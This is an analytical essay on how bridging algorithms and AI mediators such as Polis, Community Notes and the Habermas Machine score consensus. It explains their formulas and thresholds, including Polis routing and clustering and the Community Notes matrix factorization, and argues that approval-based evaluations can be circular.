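# AI mediators, bridging algorithms and the standards of consensus they are judged by

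## What these systems do and when an evaluation is circular

Bridging algorithms and AI mediators are computer systems for finding statements that a divided group of people can accept. Some sort through texts that people have written, and others write their own. Taiwan used one to look for common ground on regulating Uber, a German political party used one to work out its platform, and X, formerly Twitter, uses one to decide which corrections appear under misleading posts. Every such system needs a rule for telling good statements from bad ones, and the rule is usually based on some form of approval. This makes the systems hard to judge, because software that searches for approval tends to find it, and the approval then looks like proof that the statement is good.

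The nonprofit Computational Democracy Project maintains Polis, an open-source web application that dates from 2012. *Polis* (Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues, 2021) describes how it works. An organizer poses an open question. Participants submit short statements in their own words and vote agree, disagree or pass on other people's statements, which appear one at a time. Using only the votes and not the wording of the statements, the software sorts people who voted alike into opinion groups and lists the statements that all the groups tend to accept. Close to 2,000 people took part in the Taiwanese conversation about Uber in 2015. They split into a camp for ride-hailing apps and a camp against, but both wanted drivers to carry liability insurance. Austria's climate assembly reached more than 5,000 people through Polis in 2022, and the German party Aufstehen drew 33,547 into a single conversation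 in 2018, by the Computational Democracy Project's count.

Community Notes adds short corrections or background to posts on X. It began in January 2021 as a pilot called Birdwatch. Volunteers write notes and rate each other's notes for helpfulness. A public algorithm then gives each note one of three statuses, based on agreement among raters who normally disagree. Only notes with the status Currently Rated Helpful appear under posts for all X users. AI programs have also been able to write notes since September 2025, but people still do the rating. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) explains this arrangement. In *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms*, DiResta (2026) describes building one of these programs to answer election rumours. Meta, TikTok and YouTube have adopted schemes similar to Community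 Notes.

The Habermas Machine, a Google DeepMind research system named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, writes statements meant to express what a small group can accept. The group's members, typically five people, each write a private paragraph on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafts many candidate statements. A second model, a reward model trained on how people rank such texts, predicts each member's ranking, and the system returns the winner of this simulated election. The members then criticize the statement and the system revises it. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, report experiments with 5,734 people in the United Kingdom, including a virtual citizens' assembly.

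### Criterion, endorsement and bridging

A system's criterion is the rule by which it scores or selects statements. In Polis and the Habermas Machine, the criterion starts from endorsement, a participant's reported agreement with a statement. Tessler and colleagues asked people, "do you personally agree with this statement?" Community Notes differs slightly because its raters report whether a note helps, not whether they agree with it. *Habermolt* (2026) describes a later system in the line of the Habermas Machine that differs much more. Its AI agents write and rank the candidate statements on behalf of their users, so a statement can win without any person endorsing it.

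Bridging means favouring items that win approval from people who usually disagree with one another. Suppose 100 people fall into a group of 70 and a group of 30. One statement is approved by 63 of the larger group and 3 of the smaller, and another by 42 and 18. The first statement has more support overall, by 66 people to 60. *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (2026) uses perhaps the simplest bridging score, the lower of the two groups' agreement rates, and by that score the second statement wins by 60% to 10%. Community Notes started with a simple head count. In its first pilot, a note needed 84% helpful ratings, according to *The Making of Community Notes* (Baxter, Coleman and colleagues, November 2024), and the bridging algorithm came later. The Habermas Machine combines the predicted rankings of individuals, and its rule does not use groups.

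### Where a criterion enters

A criterion can affect what people or models write, which texts the system selects, and how researchers measure success. In Polis, it mainly affects selection. Agreement makes a statement more likely to come up for a vote, and agreement across the opinion groups moves it up the final list. The criterion may also affect writing, because organizers can let participants watch the consensus statements emerge while they are still writing their own. Small and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet studied how this display affects behaviour.

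X's own AI program, the Community Writer, applies one criterion, helpfulness as judged by raters, at all three points. One of its two writing models was further trained on what raters had found helpful. For each post, the program generates up to three drafts with each model and keeps the one from each that another model predicts will be most helpful. Filters then discard notes that are unlikely to reach Helpful status. The program also deletes published notes if their early ratings are poor, sometimes after only three ratings. Miller and colleagues, who work on Community Notes at SpaceXAI, measure its success by the same criterion. They report that in June 2026 the Community Writer produced 41% of all proposed notes but 52% of those that became Helpful. They count a note as "low quality" if raters voted it down or its author deleted it.

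This is a sound measure of supply because human raters decided those outcomes and could have rejected the notes. But "quality" here means rating status, and the data don't establish accuracy. The accuracy study that Miller and colleagues cite appeared in 2024, before X admitted its first AI writer.

### What endorsement can and cannot establish

The claim that participants endorse a statement needs different evidence from the claim that the statement is fair, true or well reasoned, though press releases often make both claims in a single sentence.

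Asking people whether they endorse the text is enough to test the claim about endorsement. That claim is worth making because a group that has to act together needs a text its members will put their names to. Tessler and colleagues say openly that they built the Habermas Machine to maximize group approval. Keith Coleman, who leads Community Notes, makes a similar case in the interview with Baxter and colleagues. He argues that notes are meant to inform people, so a correct note that informs nobody may not be worth showing, and could reduce trust in the program if readers find the note biased. That choice is defensible, but it means withholding some true notes. *Community Notes* (2025), a study of the program across languages, warns that bridging may neglect claims that are verifiably true or false but contentious.

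Endorsement is at best evidence for the claim about fairness, truth or reasoning, and its strength depends on how much more often true statements win approval than false ones. Jay Baxter, the engineer who led the early work on the Community Notes algorithm, thinks the gap is wide there, because people who have disagreed substantially tend to call the same note helpful only when it is also very accurate. He may well be right, but more ratings cannot settle this empirical question, so someone has to check the notes against another source.

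The gap between the rates at which accurate and inaccurate notes reach Helpful status can also shrink. Suppose, with invented figures, that the rates are 20% and 2%. Helpful status then multiplies the odds that a note is accurate by ten. If a writer, human or machine, gets so good at pleasing raters that the rate for inaccurate notes rises to 15%, the status multiplies the odds by only about 1.3, and no one could detect the change from the ratings alone.

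The standard worry about statements that everyone can accept is that they are vague, which is reasonable but easy to overstate. Because of this worry, *Agora* (2026), which presents a tool for teaching people to find consensus, scores a statement's quality separately from its support. It gives "the wage should be fair" as a sentence that might do well on support and badly on quality. But *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* looked for a link between ambiguity and bridging scores in four Polis datasets and found no significant one in any of them. So a high bridging score is not evidence that a statement is vague, or that its argument is sound.

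Palomo Hernández argues in *Towards Automating Deliberation?* (2025) that the Habermas Machine overrates agreement as a goal of democratic deliberation and confines people to writing and scoring opinions in private. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) draws on several such critiques to argue that participants should be able to trace, contest and reshape how a system represents what they said. Ratings of the finished text do not measure these qualities of the process.

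### Circular evaluation

An evaluation is circular when the following hold together:

- The system used some criterion to write or select its output.
- The measure of success repeats that criterion, either by reading off the same score or by putting the same question to people again.
- The evaluators credit the output with a different quality, and have no separate evidence that the criterion tracks it.

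On this definition, whether an evaluation is circular depends on both the measure and the claim it is used to support. The same approval figure can be good evidence for one claim and circular for another. The remedy is an outside standard, a measure of success that played no part in producing or selecting the output.

In a hypothetical example, a town council wants a statement on whether to close the high street to cars. Two hundred residents write down their opinions, and a system drafts 16 statements from them. Its reward model predicts the approval each draft would get. The predictions average 60%, and the highest is 78%. The council shows the top-scoring draft to the residents, and 152 of the 200, or 76%, say they agree with it.

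The vote could have shown that the reward model was worthless. Suppose all 16 drafts would really have got 60% approval, and the predictions differed only through random errors with a standard deviation of 10 points. The highest of 16 such predictions is on average about 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, so the chosen draft would still have had a forecast of about 78%, but actual approval would have been near 60%. It was 76%, which with 200 voters is too far above 60% to be chance. So the reward model's predictions do distinguish popular drafts from unpopular ones, and the residents do endorse the statement. The forecast alone would have shown neither, because the highest of 16 predictions would be high even if the predictions differed only by random error.

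Now suppose 30 of the residents had written that they cannot reach the pharmacy without a car, and the winning draft leaves them out. Another draft mentioned them but lost, with forecast support of 66%. The council cannot detect the omission from the vote. The 48 residents who withheld their agreement could include all 30, but a fair draft could also have had 48 people against it. The council can accurately announce that 76% of residents support the statement, but if it offers that figure as proof that the statement fairly represents the town, the evaluation is circular.

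To test fairness, the council could give the 200 opinions to readers who know nothing about the forecasts, have them list the positions that residents took, and check which of those positions the statement includes. The winning draft might fail this check even if it was popular.

Three questions are enough to sort most published results of this kind:

1. What quality do the evaluators claim?
2. What did the system optimize?
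3. Could the measure have come out badly although the optimization succeeded?

The answer to the last question is yes for the readers' checklist but no for the council's vote, where successful optimization means high approval. The vote still supports the claim about endorsement, since approval is what the council wants to report. It doesn't support the claim about fairness unless the council has other grounds for thinking that these residents reject unfair statements.

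Real evaluations often mix the two kinds of measure. Before Community Notes launched widely, Baxter and colleagues surveyed people across the political spectrum on whether they found the notes helpful, which is close to the criterion. They also tested the notes' accuracy and effect on sharing, and either result could have been disappointing even if the algorithm worked as intended. Tessler and colleagues asked participants to rate the quality of each statement's argument regardless of their own opinion. This is only slightly removed from endorsement, since the same people gave both ratings in the same sitting, and liking a conclusion may well affect how they judge the argument for it. For a more independent measure, the team recruited 155 outside raters to compare the Habermas Machine's statements with those of human mediators. These raters found the machine's statements clearer and more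 informative, but their ratings showed no statistical difference in how fairly the statements summarised the opinions.

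## How Polis scores consensus

Polis rates each statement by its group-informed consensus, the product of the estimated agreement rates in all the opinion groups. Most of what determines the result happens before this multiplication. The organizer, known as the convener, writes the first statements and filters later ones. The software then chooses which statements each person votes on and sorts the voters into groups, so the score can only be as good as the software's measure of who disagrees with whom. Such scores also assume that a statement with bridging support represents the group, which Revel and Pénigaud (2025) call the bridging hypothesis in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*.

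Gelauff's *It Takes Three to Converse* (2026) provides the fullest evidence on how this works in practice. Gelauff searched the web for Polis conversations with public data and found 329 export folders. After removing duplicates, demonstrations and one trivial case, and recovering one conversation from a spreadsheet, Gelauff had 271 conversations. The main analysis excludes 94 with fewer than 100 voters, 50 without a single clear voting period, 2 with suspicious votes and 6 that Gelauff set aside. The remaining 119 contain 6.9 million votes, of which 6.5 million fall within the voting periods. The median conversation had 332 participants, 128 statements and 10,449 votes, and ran for 11 days. The sample isn't random, because it includes only conversations with public data, and one Slovak organization ran 22 of them. The study is also observational, so its evidence about causes is weaker than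 its evidence about what happened.

### Seed statements and moderation

A conversation opens with seed statements from the convener, which give the first participants something to vote on. Polis' *Seed Comments* recommends that these cover both sides of the issue. Gelauff found a median of 23 opening seeds per conversation and a maximum of 142. Seeds made up 17.6% of all statements by the end of the median conversation, but 77% in one.

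About 29% of votes on opening seed statements were disagreements, compared with 17% of votes on participants' own statements. Conveners may be more willing to write something contentious, or participants may feel pressure to word their ideas agreeably, but the data can't distinguish between these explanations. Statements that split people do the most to define the opinion groups, so seeds may well influence the groups out of proportion to their number.

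Participants can add statements of up to 140 characters. Polis automatically records the author as agreeing, though people sometimes submit views they don't hold. Gelauff used authors' other votes to predict their stance on 6,980 of these statements, and predicted disagreement for 18.5%. The prediction is rough, and one automatic vote hardly matters for a statement with 80 other votes, though it matters more for one with three.

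The convener then decides which statements participants see. Under strict moderation, participants see only the statements that the convener has approved. Under permissive moderation, they see every statement that the convener hasn't removed. Of the 115 conversations with a known policy, 59 used strict moderation. The Computational Democracy Project's *Moderation* advises conveners to reject spam, duplicates and statements that contain more than one idea, since nobody can tell which of the ideas a vote refers to. Participants who submit a statement never learn whether the convener accepted it.

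Moderators remove many of the statements that participants submit. In Taiwan's Uber conversation, moderation helped to reduce nearly 200 statements to 98, according to Small and colleagues. Across 112 of the conversations in Gelauff's study, conveners rejected about 45% of submitted statements, although a few large conversations account for much of that total. Rejected statements that had already collected ten or more votes had drawn 9.3 percentage points less agreement than comparable statements in the same conversation. This was mostly because more participants passed on them, with no clear increase in disagreement. The pattern is more consistent with conveners removing unclear or irrelevant statements than with conveners suppressing unpopular ones, but the comparison does not cover statements rejected before anyone could vote on them.

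Conveners can also change a statement's wording. Polis has no way to edit statements, so the convener has to reject the original and submit a new version as a seed. Conveners added seeds partway through 61% of the conversations. Gelauff compared these late seeds with participants' statements and found that 9.8% closely matched an earlier statement, while only 0.2% matched a later one. Some of the seeds that matched earlier statements are probably rewrites, though the exports don't confirm any single case. The practice is legitimate, and the project suggests it for splitting a statement that contains two ideas, but it means that people may end up endorsing the convener's wording.

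### Which statements people vote on

Participants cannot choose their next statement. The software draws it at random, and the chance of each statement is proportional to its priority:

priority = [(1 − p) × a × (1 + E) × (1 + 8 × 2^(−S/5))]²

Here S is the number of votes the statement has received. The estimated agreement rate, a, is (agrees + 1) / (S + 2), and the estimated pass rate, p, is (passes + 1) / (S + 2). E, the statement's extremity, is its distance from the centre of the map of opinion that the next step produces. It is high for statements that separate people. The last factor helps new statements, starting at 9 and falling to 5 after five votes and 3 after ten.

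The Computational Democracy Project's *FAQ* says that Polis prioritizes divisive statements because consensus statements reveal less about groups. That describes the effect of E, but the formula also contains a, which boosts statements that people agree with. Suppose two statements are equally extreme, but all ten votes on one are agrees and all ten on the other are disagrees. Their values of a are 11/12 and 1/12, so after squaring, Polis is 121 times as likely to show the first. With 30 unanimous votes on each, it is 961 times as likely. A government could also learn about common ground from a proposal that everyone rejects, but Polis soon shows such a proposal to few people.

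Early passes lower a statement's priority even more because they reduce both a and 1 − p. If the first five voters pass on one statement and agree with another of equal extremity, the second has 1,296 times the priority of the first. The developers are unsure about this rule. The Computational Democracy Project's *Comment Routing* explains that passes suggest unclear or irrelevant wording, but mentions a debate over whether people also pass on expert opinions because of the technical language.

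Gelauff found that Polis gave all statements equal priority until it introduced this weighting in January 2018, and did so again from March 2025 to July 2026 because of a bug. The 2015 Uber conversation therefore had no weighted routing. Gelauff notes that the bug offers a natural experiment on whether the weighting raises measured agreement, but does not carry it out, so the effect is still unknown. Of the 21,432 statements with at least ten votes from people other than the author, 81.7% drew more agreement than disagreement, and some of that may be due to routing.

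Routing matters more when a conversation has more statements. In the Uber conversation, participants voted on an average of 10.57 of the 197 statements, or about 5% (Halpern, Kehne and colleagues, 2022, *Representation with Incomplete Votes*). Gelauff found two kinds of conversation. In 48 conversations, few statements were open for voting, and the median participant voted on about 93% of them. In 64 others, the convener approved many more statements, and the median participant voted on only 15%. People put in similar effort in both kinds, casting a median of 33 and 27 votes in a first session of just under four minutes. In the second kind, the software therefore selects the small share of statements that each person sees.

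Timing has a similar effect. Only about 8% of participants came back for a second session, so most people who voted early never saw the statements that arrived late. A convener can stop accepting new statements partway through. The Computational Democracy Project's *Closing Commenting Early* presents this as a way to collect enough votes on each statement, though people who join after the cutoff can only vote, not add statements.

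### How the software forms opinion groups

Polis puts the votes into a table with a row for each participant and a column for each statement. An agree counts as +1, a disagree as −1 and a pass as 0. Most cells are empty, and the software fills each one with the average vote on that statement. It leaves out participants with fewer than seven votes, unless they voted on everything available. In the Uber conversation, this rule helped reduce the number of participants from nearly 2,000 to 1,238.

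Principal component analysis, a standard statistical method, then reduces the table to two dimensions. The first is the weighted combination of statements on which participants differ most, and the second is the combination that captures as much of the remaining difference as possible. Each participant becomes a point on a map. In the Uber conversation, the first dimension separated supporters of ride-hailing from opponents and captured 22% of the variation in votes. The second related mostly to regulation and captured 6.2%. Polis forms its groups from this map, so it grouped participants without using about 72% of the variation.

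Filling the gaps with averages also makes people who have voted on few statements look like moderates. To correct this, the software multiplies each participant's distance from the centre by the square root of (all statements / statements voted on). A person who voted on 25 statements out of 100 moves twice as far from the centre. Small and colleagues call the correction "somewhat ad hoc". It assumes that people's first votes are typical of the rest, but weighted routing tends to show them the most revealing statements first.

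Polis groups participants by k-means clustering, which places a chosen number of centres, k, on the map, assigns each participant to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average position of its members and repeats until little changes. To save computing, Polis first makes up to 100 small clusters and then groups those. It tries every k from two to five and picks the one with the best silhouette coefficient, which measures how much closer people are to their own group than to the nearest other group. A new k must score best four times in a row before Polis adopts it, so that the display doesn't keep changing. The Computational Democracy Project's *Opinion Groups* says the developers chose k-means because it is predictable and easy to interpret, although it can find only a limited range of patterns. It also says there is no single right way to detect opinion groups.

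Polis divides participants into at least two opinion groups even if they agree on nearly everything, so a finding of two groups is weak evidence that a public is divided. Of the 114 conversations for which Gelauff had the reported number of groups, 85 had two, 20 had three, 6 had four and 3 had five. Press reports and research papers often lead with the number of groups as a discovery about the public.

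### The group-informed consensus score

For each opinion group, the software estimates the chance that a member agrees with the statement, and then it multiplies the estimates together. The Computational Democracy Project's *Group Informed Consensus* gives the estimate as:

(agrees + 1) / (votes + 2)

Suppose 100 people in three opinion groups vote on two proposals about night buses.

| | Group A (50 votes) | Group B (40 votes) | Group C (10 votes) | Overall agreement | Score |
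|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buses on every route | 48 agree | 38 agree | 1 agrees | 87% | 0.15 |
| Buses on main routes | 37 agree | 30 agree | 7 agree | 74% | 0.36 |

The first score is 49/52 × 39/42 × 2/12, or 0.94 × 0.93 × 0.17, which is about 0.15. The second is 38/52 × 31/42 × 8/12, or 0.73 × 0.74 × 0.67, which is about 0.36. The proposal for main routes scores more than twice as high, although 13 fewer people support it.

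Group C causes the whole difference. If nine of its members, rather than one, had supported buses on every route, that proposal would have scored 0.73, so eight votes in the smallest group cut the score by four fifths. If eight supporters in group A had changed their minds instead, the score would have fallen only from 0.73 to 0.61.

The designers wanted the score to prevent a "tyranny of the majority", in which a couple of large groups get their way, and they expect it to favour statements with 70–80% support in every group. The Computational Democracy Project's planning notes also warn that even 90% agreement can conceal an important minority view. When votes are sparse, the added 1 and 2 prevent division by zero and keep a group's estimate near one half until enough of its members have voted.

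The formula also counts a pass as a vote but not as an agree, so a pass lowers the score as much as a disagree does. If all ten people in group C had passed because the subject didn't concern them, the proposal would have scored the same as if they had all opposed it. A statement that nobody has voted on scores ½ × ½ × ½, or 0.125, which is close to the 0.15 for a proposal with 87% support. The score alone therefore doesn't show whether a small group rejects a statement or hardly anyone has seen it.

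The smallest groups have the most power per person, but their estimates are based on the fewest votes. In Gelauff's study, the median conversation had about 79 votes per statement, so an opinion group that cast a tenth of them would have cast about eight. If 70% of that group would agree with a statement, a sample of eight could easily contain seven agrees or only four. The group's estimate would be 0.8 in the first case and 0.5 in the second, and the score would change in the same proportion.

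Splitting people into more groups makes this worse. *Bridging Voting and Deliberation with Algorithms* (2025) describes a Taiwanese consultation on AI regulation in December 2024, in which 104 people voted online and Polis reported five opinion groups, an average of about 21 people each. Extra groups also lower the scores. A statement with 75% support in every group scores about 0.56 with two groups and 0.24 with five. Scores from different conversations therefore aren't comparable, and the number of groups can change which statement scores highest. The designers write on the page that defines the score that it can vary significantly with the choice of opinion groups, which makes the choice of clustering method important.

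A high score also doesn't mean that every group will find its concerns in the results. Polis lists separately the statements that best distinguish each group, but Halpern and colleagues note that this procedure has no formal guarantee. They propose a minimum standard from voting theory. If a report lists ten statements, any tenth of the participants who all agree with the same statement should include at least one person who agrees with something on the list. They also designed a routing method that meets a version of this standard even when each person votes on only a small fraction of the statements. This may matter to participants, because Gelauff cites a randomized trial by Venkat (2024) in which people felt better represented by a summary from a voting-theory method than by the one from Polis.

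Since Polis scores each statement separately, the high-scoring statements may not form a shared position. Connor (2026), in *Computing consensus*, quotes Rogier de la Rive Box, who leads a Dutch civic association that stopped using Polis after one trial. De la Rive Box saw no substantive connection between the statements that Polis had identified as consensus, and doubted that the word applied. Connor argues more broadly that Polis substitutes a pattern that a computer finds in people's votes for consensus that they reach by talking. De la Rive Box's experience is that of one convener, but the objection is sound as far as the score goes, because participants never say whether they would accept the high-scoring statements together, as they would have to accept a law. In Taiwan, the vTaiwan process left that question to face-to-face meetings after the online vote.

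### How votes, groups and routing affect one another

Polis sorts participants into opinion groups by their votes and defines consensus in terms of those groups. The votes it collects depend on routing, which selects the statements each participant sees. Routing depends on the statements' extremity, which the software calculates from the same votes.

Imagine that a wheelchair user in a large conversation submits a statement about ramps on day five. The first five people who see it don't use ramps, and they pass. Its priority drops sharply, so few of the other wheelchair users ever see it. Without their votes, the statement can't get a high score. It also can't help group them together on the map, so they may end up spread across the larger groups. The final report would then omit both the statement and the minority that the score is supposed to protect. Each step in this invented case follows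 from the published rules.

The loop also limits what a high score can prove. A statement that splits participants helps to create the groups, and then scores badly because those groups disagree about it. Polis therefore tests each statement against groups that depend partly on the votes on that statement. Agreement between two opinion groups is a weaker finding than agreement between taxi drivers and Uber drivers, because people's occupations don't depend on how they voted.

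Conveners can collect that independent information through Polis's meta-statements, such as "I currently own a cat", which describe the participant rather than the issue. The software gives them a high fixed priority and leaves them out of the clustering. A convener could use them to compare agreement among, say, drivers and passengers without relying on the opinion groups.

### Why the groups cannot be reproduced from the votes

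Polis publishes its code and many conveners publish their data, so it should be possible to check a reported result. Gelauff tried to recover the reported clusters from the exported votes but could not meaningfully do so. The main reason is that Polis repeatedly recalculates the groups during voting, starting each time from the previous result. This saves computing but makes the final groups depend on the order of events as well as on the final votes. The export contains only the last state, without the times of the calculations or a log of when the convener approved and rejected statements. Gelauff also ran into several bugs in the code.

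To see how much this history matters, Gelauff recalculated the number of groups from scratch, using the final votes and the same range of two to five. The result matched the reported number in 70 of 112 conversations, was higher in 33 and lower in 9. Random starting points probably don't explain the differences, since repeated runs with different ones gave identical results 97.8% of the time. Gelauff does not claim that the new numbers are more correct. But group-informed consensus multiplies one estimate per group, so in 42 conversations the recalculation would have changed how many estimates were multiplied, even though the votes were the same.

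Gelauff advises conveners to run their own analysis after voting closes and to state the choices they make. They need to clean the data first, because the exports include votes on statements that the convener later rejected. Polis excludes these votes when it forms the groups, but the exports in Gelauff's collection contain 180,944 of them.

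## How Community Notes scores helpfulness

Community Notes places every rater on a continuous scale, based on their past ratings, rather than sorting people into opinion groups. It then estimates how much of a note's support the raters' positions cannot explain, and uses that unexplained part as the note's score. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022) introduced this method in *Birdwatch*, during the pilot. One advantage they see is that it avoids clustering, which brings its own assumptions.

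### The model

A rater can call a note Helpful, Somewhat Helpful or Not Helpful, and the software records these answers as 1, 0.5 and 0. In *Community Notes undermoderate polarizing content by design creating risks in electoral processes*, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025) analysed 133 million ratings and found that 59.5% were Helpful, 37.5% Not Helpful and only 3.0% Somewhat Helpful.

The software fits one equation to all the ratings at once:

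predicted rating = general mean + rater intercept + note intercept + (rater factor × note factor)

The general mean captures raters' overall tendency to call notes helpful. The rater intercept captures each rater's leniency, so approval from someone who likes nearly everything adds little to a note's score. The model also multiplies the rater's viewpoint factor by the note's, which raises the predicted rating when the two have the same sign and lowers it when they have opposite signs. The note intercept captures whatever makes raters like or dislike the note regardless of leniency and viewpoint, and X uses it as the helpfulness score.

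The software starts with a huge table of raters and notes, nearly all of it empty, and looks for the intercepts and factors that bring its predictions closest to the ratings people gave. Recommender systems commonly use this technique, called matrix factorization, to predict what each user will like. Community Notes uses it to give each note one score that applies to all users. The software has no information about anyone's politics and does not use the text of the notes.

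In an invented example, the general mean is 0.2, all rater intercepts are 0, and every rater's factor is +1 or −1. Nine raters on the +1 side rate note A 1, and one rater on the −1 side rates it 0. Note B's ratings average 0.7 on each side.

| | Average on the +1 side | Average on the −1 side | Average of all ratings | Note factor | Note intercept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note A | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
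| Note B | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.0 | 0.5 |

The model matches note A's ratings if 0.2 + intercept + factor = 1 and 0.2 + intercept − factor = 0. The only solution is an intercept of 0.3 and a factor of 0.5. With a threshold of 0.40, X shows only note B, although note A has the higher average.

In this simplified setting, the intercept is the midpoint between the two sides' averages, minus the general mean. Ninety more supporters on the +1 side would not change note A's score, but one more on the −1 side would raise that side's average to 0.5 and the intercept to 0.55, so X would show the note.

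Taking the midpoint also lets strong support on one side make up for weak support on the other. A note that averages 1.0 on one side and 0.2 on the other has an intercept of 0.40, which just meets the threshold. A note that averages 0.5 on both sides gets only 0.30. Given the same votes, Polis would rank the second note as better at bridging the divide, because it multiplies agreement rates, which gives about 0.20 for the first note and 0.25 for the second.

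### Why a note needs many ratings from both sides

The example ignores regularization, a penalty that the software applies to every intercept and factor that differs from zero. Without it, two or three enthusiastic ratings could give a note a very high score. Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026), in *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes*, show how the penalty works when the other numbers are fixed. From each rating, subtract the general mean, the rater's intercept and the product of the two factors. Then:

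note intercept = sum of these adjusted ratings / (number of ratings + penalty)

Suppose the penalty is 2 and all raters are equally positive, so each adjusted rating is 0.5. Five ratings give an intercept of 2.5/7, or 0.36, so the note stays hidden. Eight ratings give exactly 0.40, and fifty give 0.48.

This effect can be large. Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, studied notes on about 1,600 posts, and 18% of the human-written ones had become Currently Rated Helpful. They then rescored a subset of notes using only ratings from people who had rated every note on the same post, which left about eight ratings per note. Only 1.9% of the human-written notes in this subset reached the threshold, mainly because they had fewer ratings.

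Much of the bridging effect also comes from regularization. Wojcik and colleagues penalized intercepts five times as heavily as factors, so that the model would explain ratings by viewpoint as far as possible before using the intercepts. Suppose only raters on the +1 side see a note, and all of them give it a 1. The note's intercept and factor then have to add up to about 0.8, but any split between them fits the ratings equally well. The penalty is smallest when the factor is five times the intercept, which puts the intercept at about 0.13. Even thousands more ratings from the same side would not bring it near 0.40.

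If the same approval came from raters with a factor of 0, viewpoint could not explain any of it, and almost the full 0.8 would go to the intercept. New raters start close to 0 because the model has little evidence about them. Goyal and colleagues see this as a vulnerability, because a newcomer has about the same factor as a neutral rater, whose ratings affect the score most. X reduces the problem by ignoring a person's ratings until they have made at least ten.

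### Thresholds and statuses

X publishes its scoring code, parts of which still carry the old name Birdwatch. In a copy from August 2025, the main thresholds were:

| Status | Condition |
|---|---|
| Currently Rated Helpful | Intercept of at least 0.40 |
| Currently Rated Not Helpful | Intercept below −0.05 − 0.8 × the size of the note factor |
| Needs More Ratings | Everything else, including any note with fewer than five ratings |

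The second condition makes it hard for a one-sided note to become Not Helpful. A note with a factor of 0.5, like note A, would need an intercept below −0.45. Explanations from the pilot give an outdated flat cut-off of −0.08.

Several other rules adjust these results. The code adds imaginary raters with extreme parameters to test how far they could move a note's score, and rejects the note if even the upper end of that range is below −0.04. Community Notes' *Update ranking-notes.md* (2025) describes a simpler rule that X added in February 2025. Under this rule, a note is Not Helpful if at least three raters on each side have rated it, neither side's average is above 0.4, and the mean of the two averages is no more than 0.3.

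A note must meet other conditions to earn Helpful status. If the people who rate it Not Helpful keep giving the same reasons, it may need an intercept of 0.50. The code also limits the size of a Helpful note's factor to 0.5. This screens out very one-sided notes, but the note with averages of 1.0 and 0.2 would pass because its factor is 0.4. An optional setting, off by default, would address such cases more directly by requiring a minimum of net helpful ratings from the minority side.

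Because scores can change quickly while ratings are still coming in, X waits at least 30 minutes for more ratings before showing a note that reaches the threshold, according to the March 2025 version of the Community Notes guide. The wait can last up to three hours if a second model predicts that the note will lose its status. Once X shows a note, it stops showing it only if the note's intercept falls 0.01 below the threshold.

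Most notes never get a verdict. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti looked at all proposed notes that called a post misleading, up to March 2025. About 12% had become Helpful and 3% Not Helpful, while the other 85% remained undecided, with the status "Needs More Ratings". That name suits a note that only three people have rated, but it is misleading for note A, which would get the same status with ten thousand ratings if they split the same way.

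Divisive subjects produce more of these deadlocks. Around the 2024 US presidential election, 6.9% of election notes became Helpful, compared with 14.7% of all notes in the same weeks. For notes about scams and impersonation, the figure was 39%. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti conclude that the system under-moderates polarizing content by design, whether or not the notes are factual. The size of the gap also depends on X's choices, because a lower threshold or a weaker penalty would let more contested notes through.

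### How raters gain and lose influence

The main model scores notes twice. The first round includes everyone with at least ten ratings and gives each note a provisional status. The software then compares people's ratings with these statuses, removes raters with poor records and scores the notes again. In the pilot data, the filters removed about half of the raters and half of the ratings.

Community Notes' *Contributor helpfulness scores* defines a rater's record as:

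(s − 10h) / t

Here t is the number of valid ratings a person has made, s is the number that matched the note's status, and h is the number of times the person rated a note helpful when other raters broadly condemned it as harassment or abuse. The result must be at least 0.66, so a person with 12 valid ratings needs eight matches. Someone who has rated one abusive note helpful needs at least 30 valid ratings, even if all of them match. The Community Notes code makes the penalty larger for the worst notes.

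A rating is valid only if the note eventually became Helpful or Not Helpful and the person rated it before its status was known. The person must also have rated it within 48 hours of the note's creation, because X publishes the ratings after that and people could copy them. Raters who also write notes must have an average note intercept of at least 0.05 and at least five Helpful notes for every Not Helpful one.

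This creates a loop in which ratings determine statuses, and statuses then determine whose ratings count. The second round excludes people who often disagree with the outcome, so the remaining raters are more likely to confirm it. Undecided notes weaken this loop because they don't affect anyone's record. A partisan can rate every election note along party lines without being penalized, as long as those notes stay undecided. The people most likely to be excluded are those who disagree with verdicts that drew support from both sides. Some of them are careless or malicious, but others may have noticed something that most raters missed.

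X also runs separate models for notes on particular topics. These models keep all raters because the filter would leave too few ratings to work with.

A second reputation score, Rating Impact, which X introduced in September 2022, determines who may write notes. It rises when a person's rating matches a note's final status and falls when it does not, and newcomers need a score of 5 before they can write. In *Auditing the Auditors*, Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues (2026) call this "consensus-based auditing" and argue that it gives people a reason to predict the outcome instead of reporting what they think. To test this, they reran the scoring algorithm on data from before and after X introduced the score.

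The share of raters on the minority side of the scale fell from 41.6% to 36.2%, and those who remained there were closer to the centre on average. Among 1,202 people who rated in both periods, viewpoint became a worse predictor of ratings, with the correlation falling from 0.79 to 0.53. Established raters also shifted more than newcomers, so turnover alone is unlikely to explain the change.

These results fit the theory that people conformed, but they would look much the same if raters had sincerely become less partisan, as X hoped. The study also has no comparison group unaffected by the new rule, and its "after" period begins in October 2022, the month Elon Musk took over the company. The evidence is suggestive, and I don't expect ratings data alone to distinguish strategic conformity from learning.

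Researchers disagree about what should replace agreement with the outcome. Alimohammadi and colleagues would give more weight to people whose ratings are steady once the model has accounted for viewpoint and leniency, so that a consistent dissenter keeps their influence. Goyal and colleagues considered and rejected similar weighting because a partisan who always votes the party line is extremely predictable, and so would look reliable even though their votes give no information about a note's quality.

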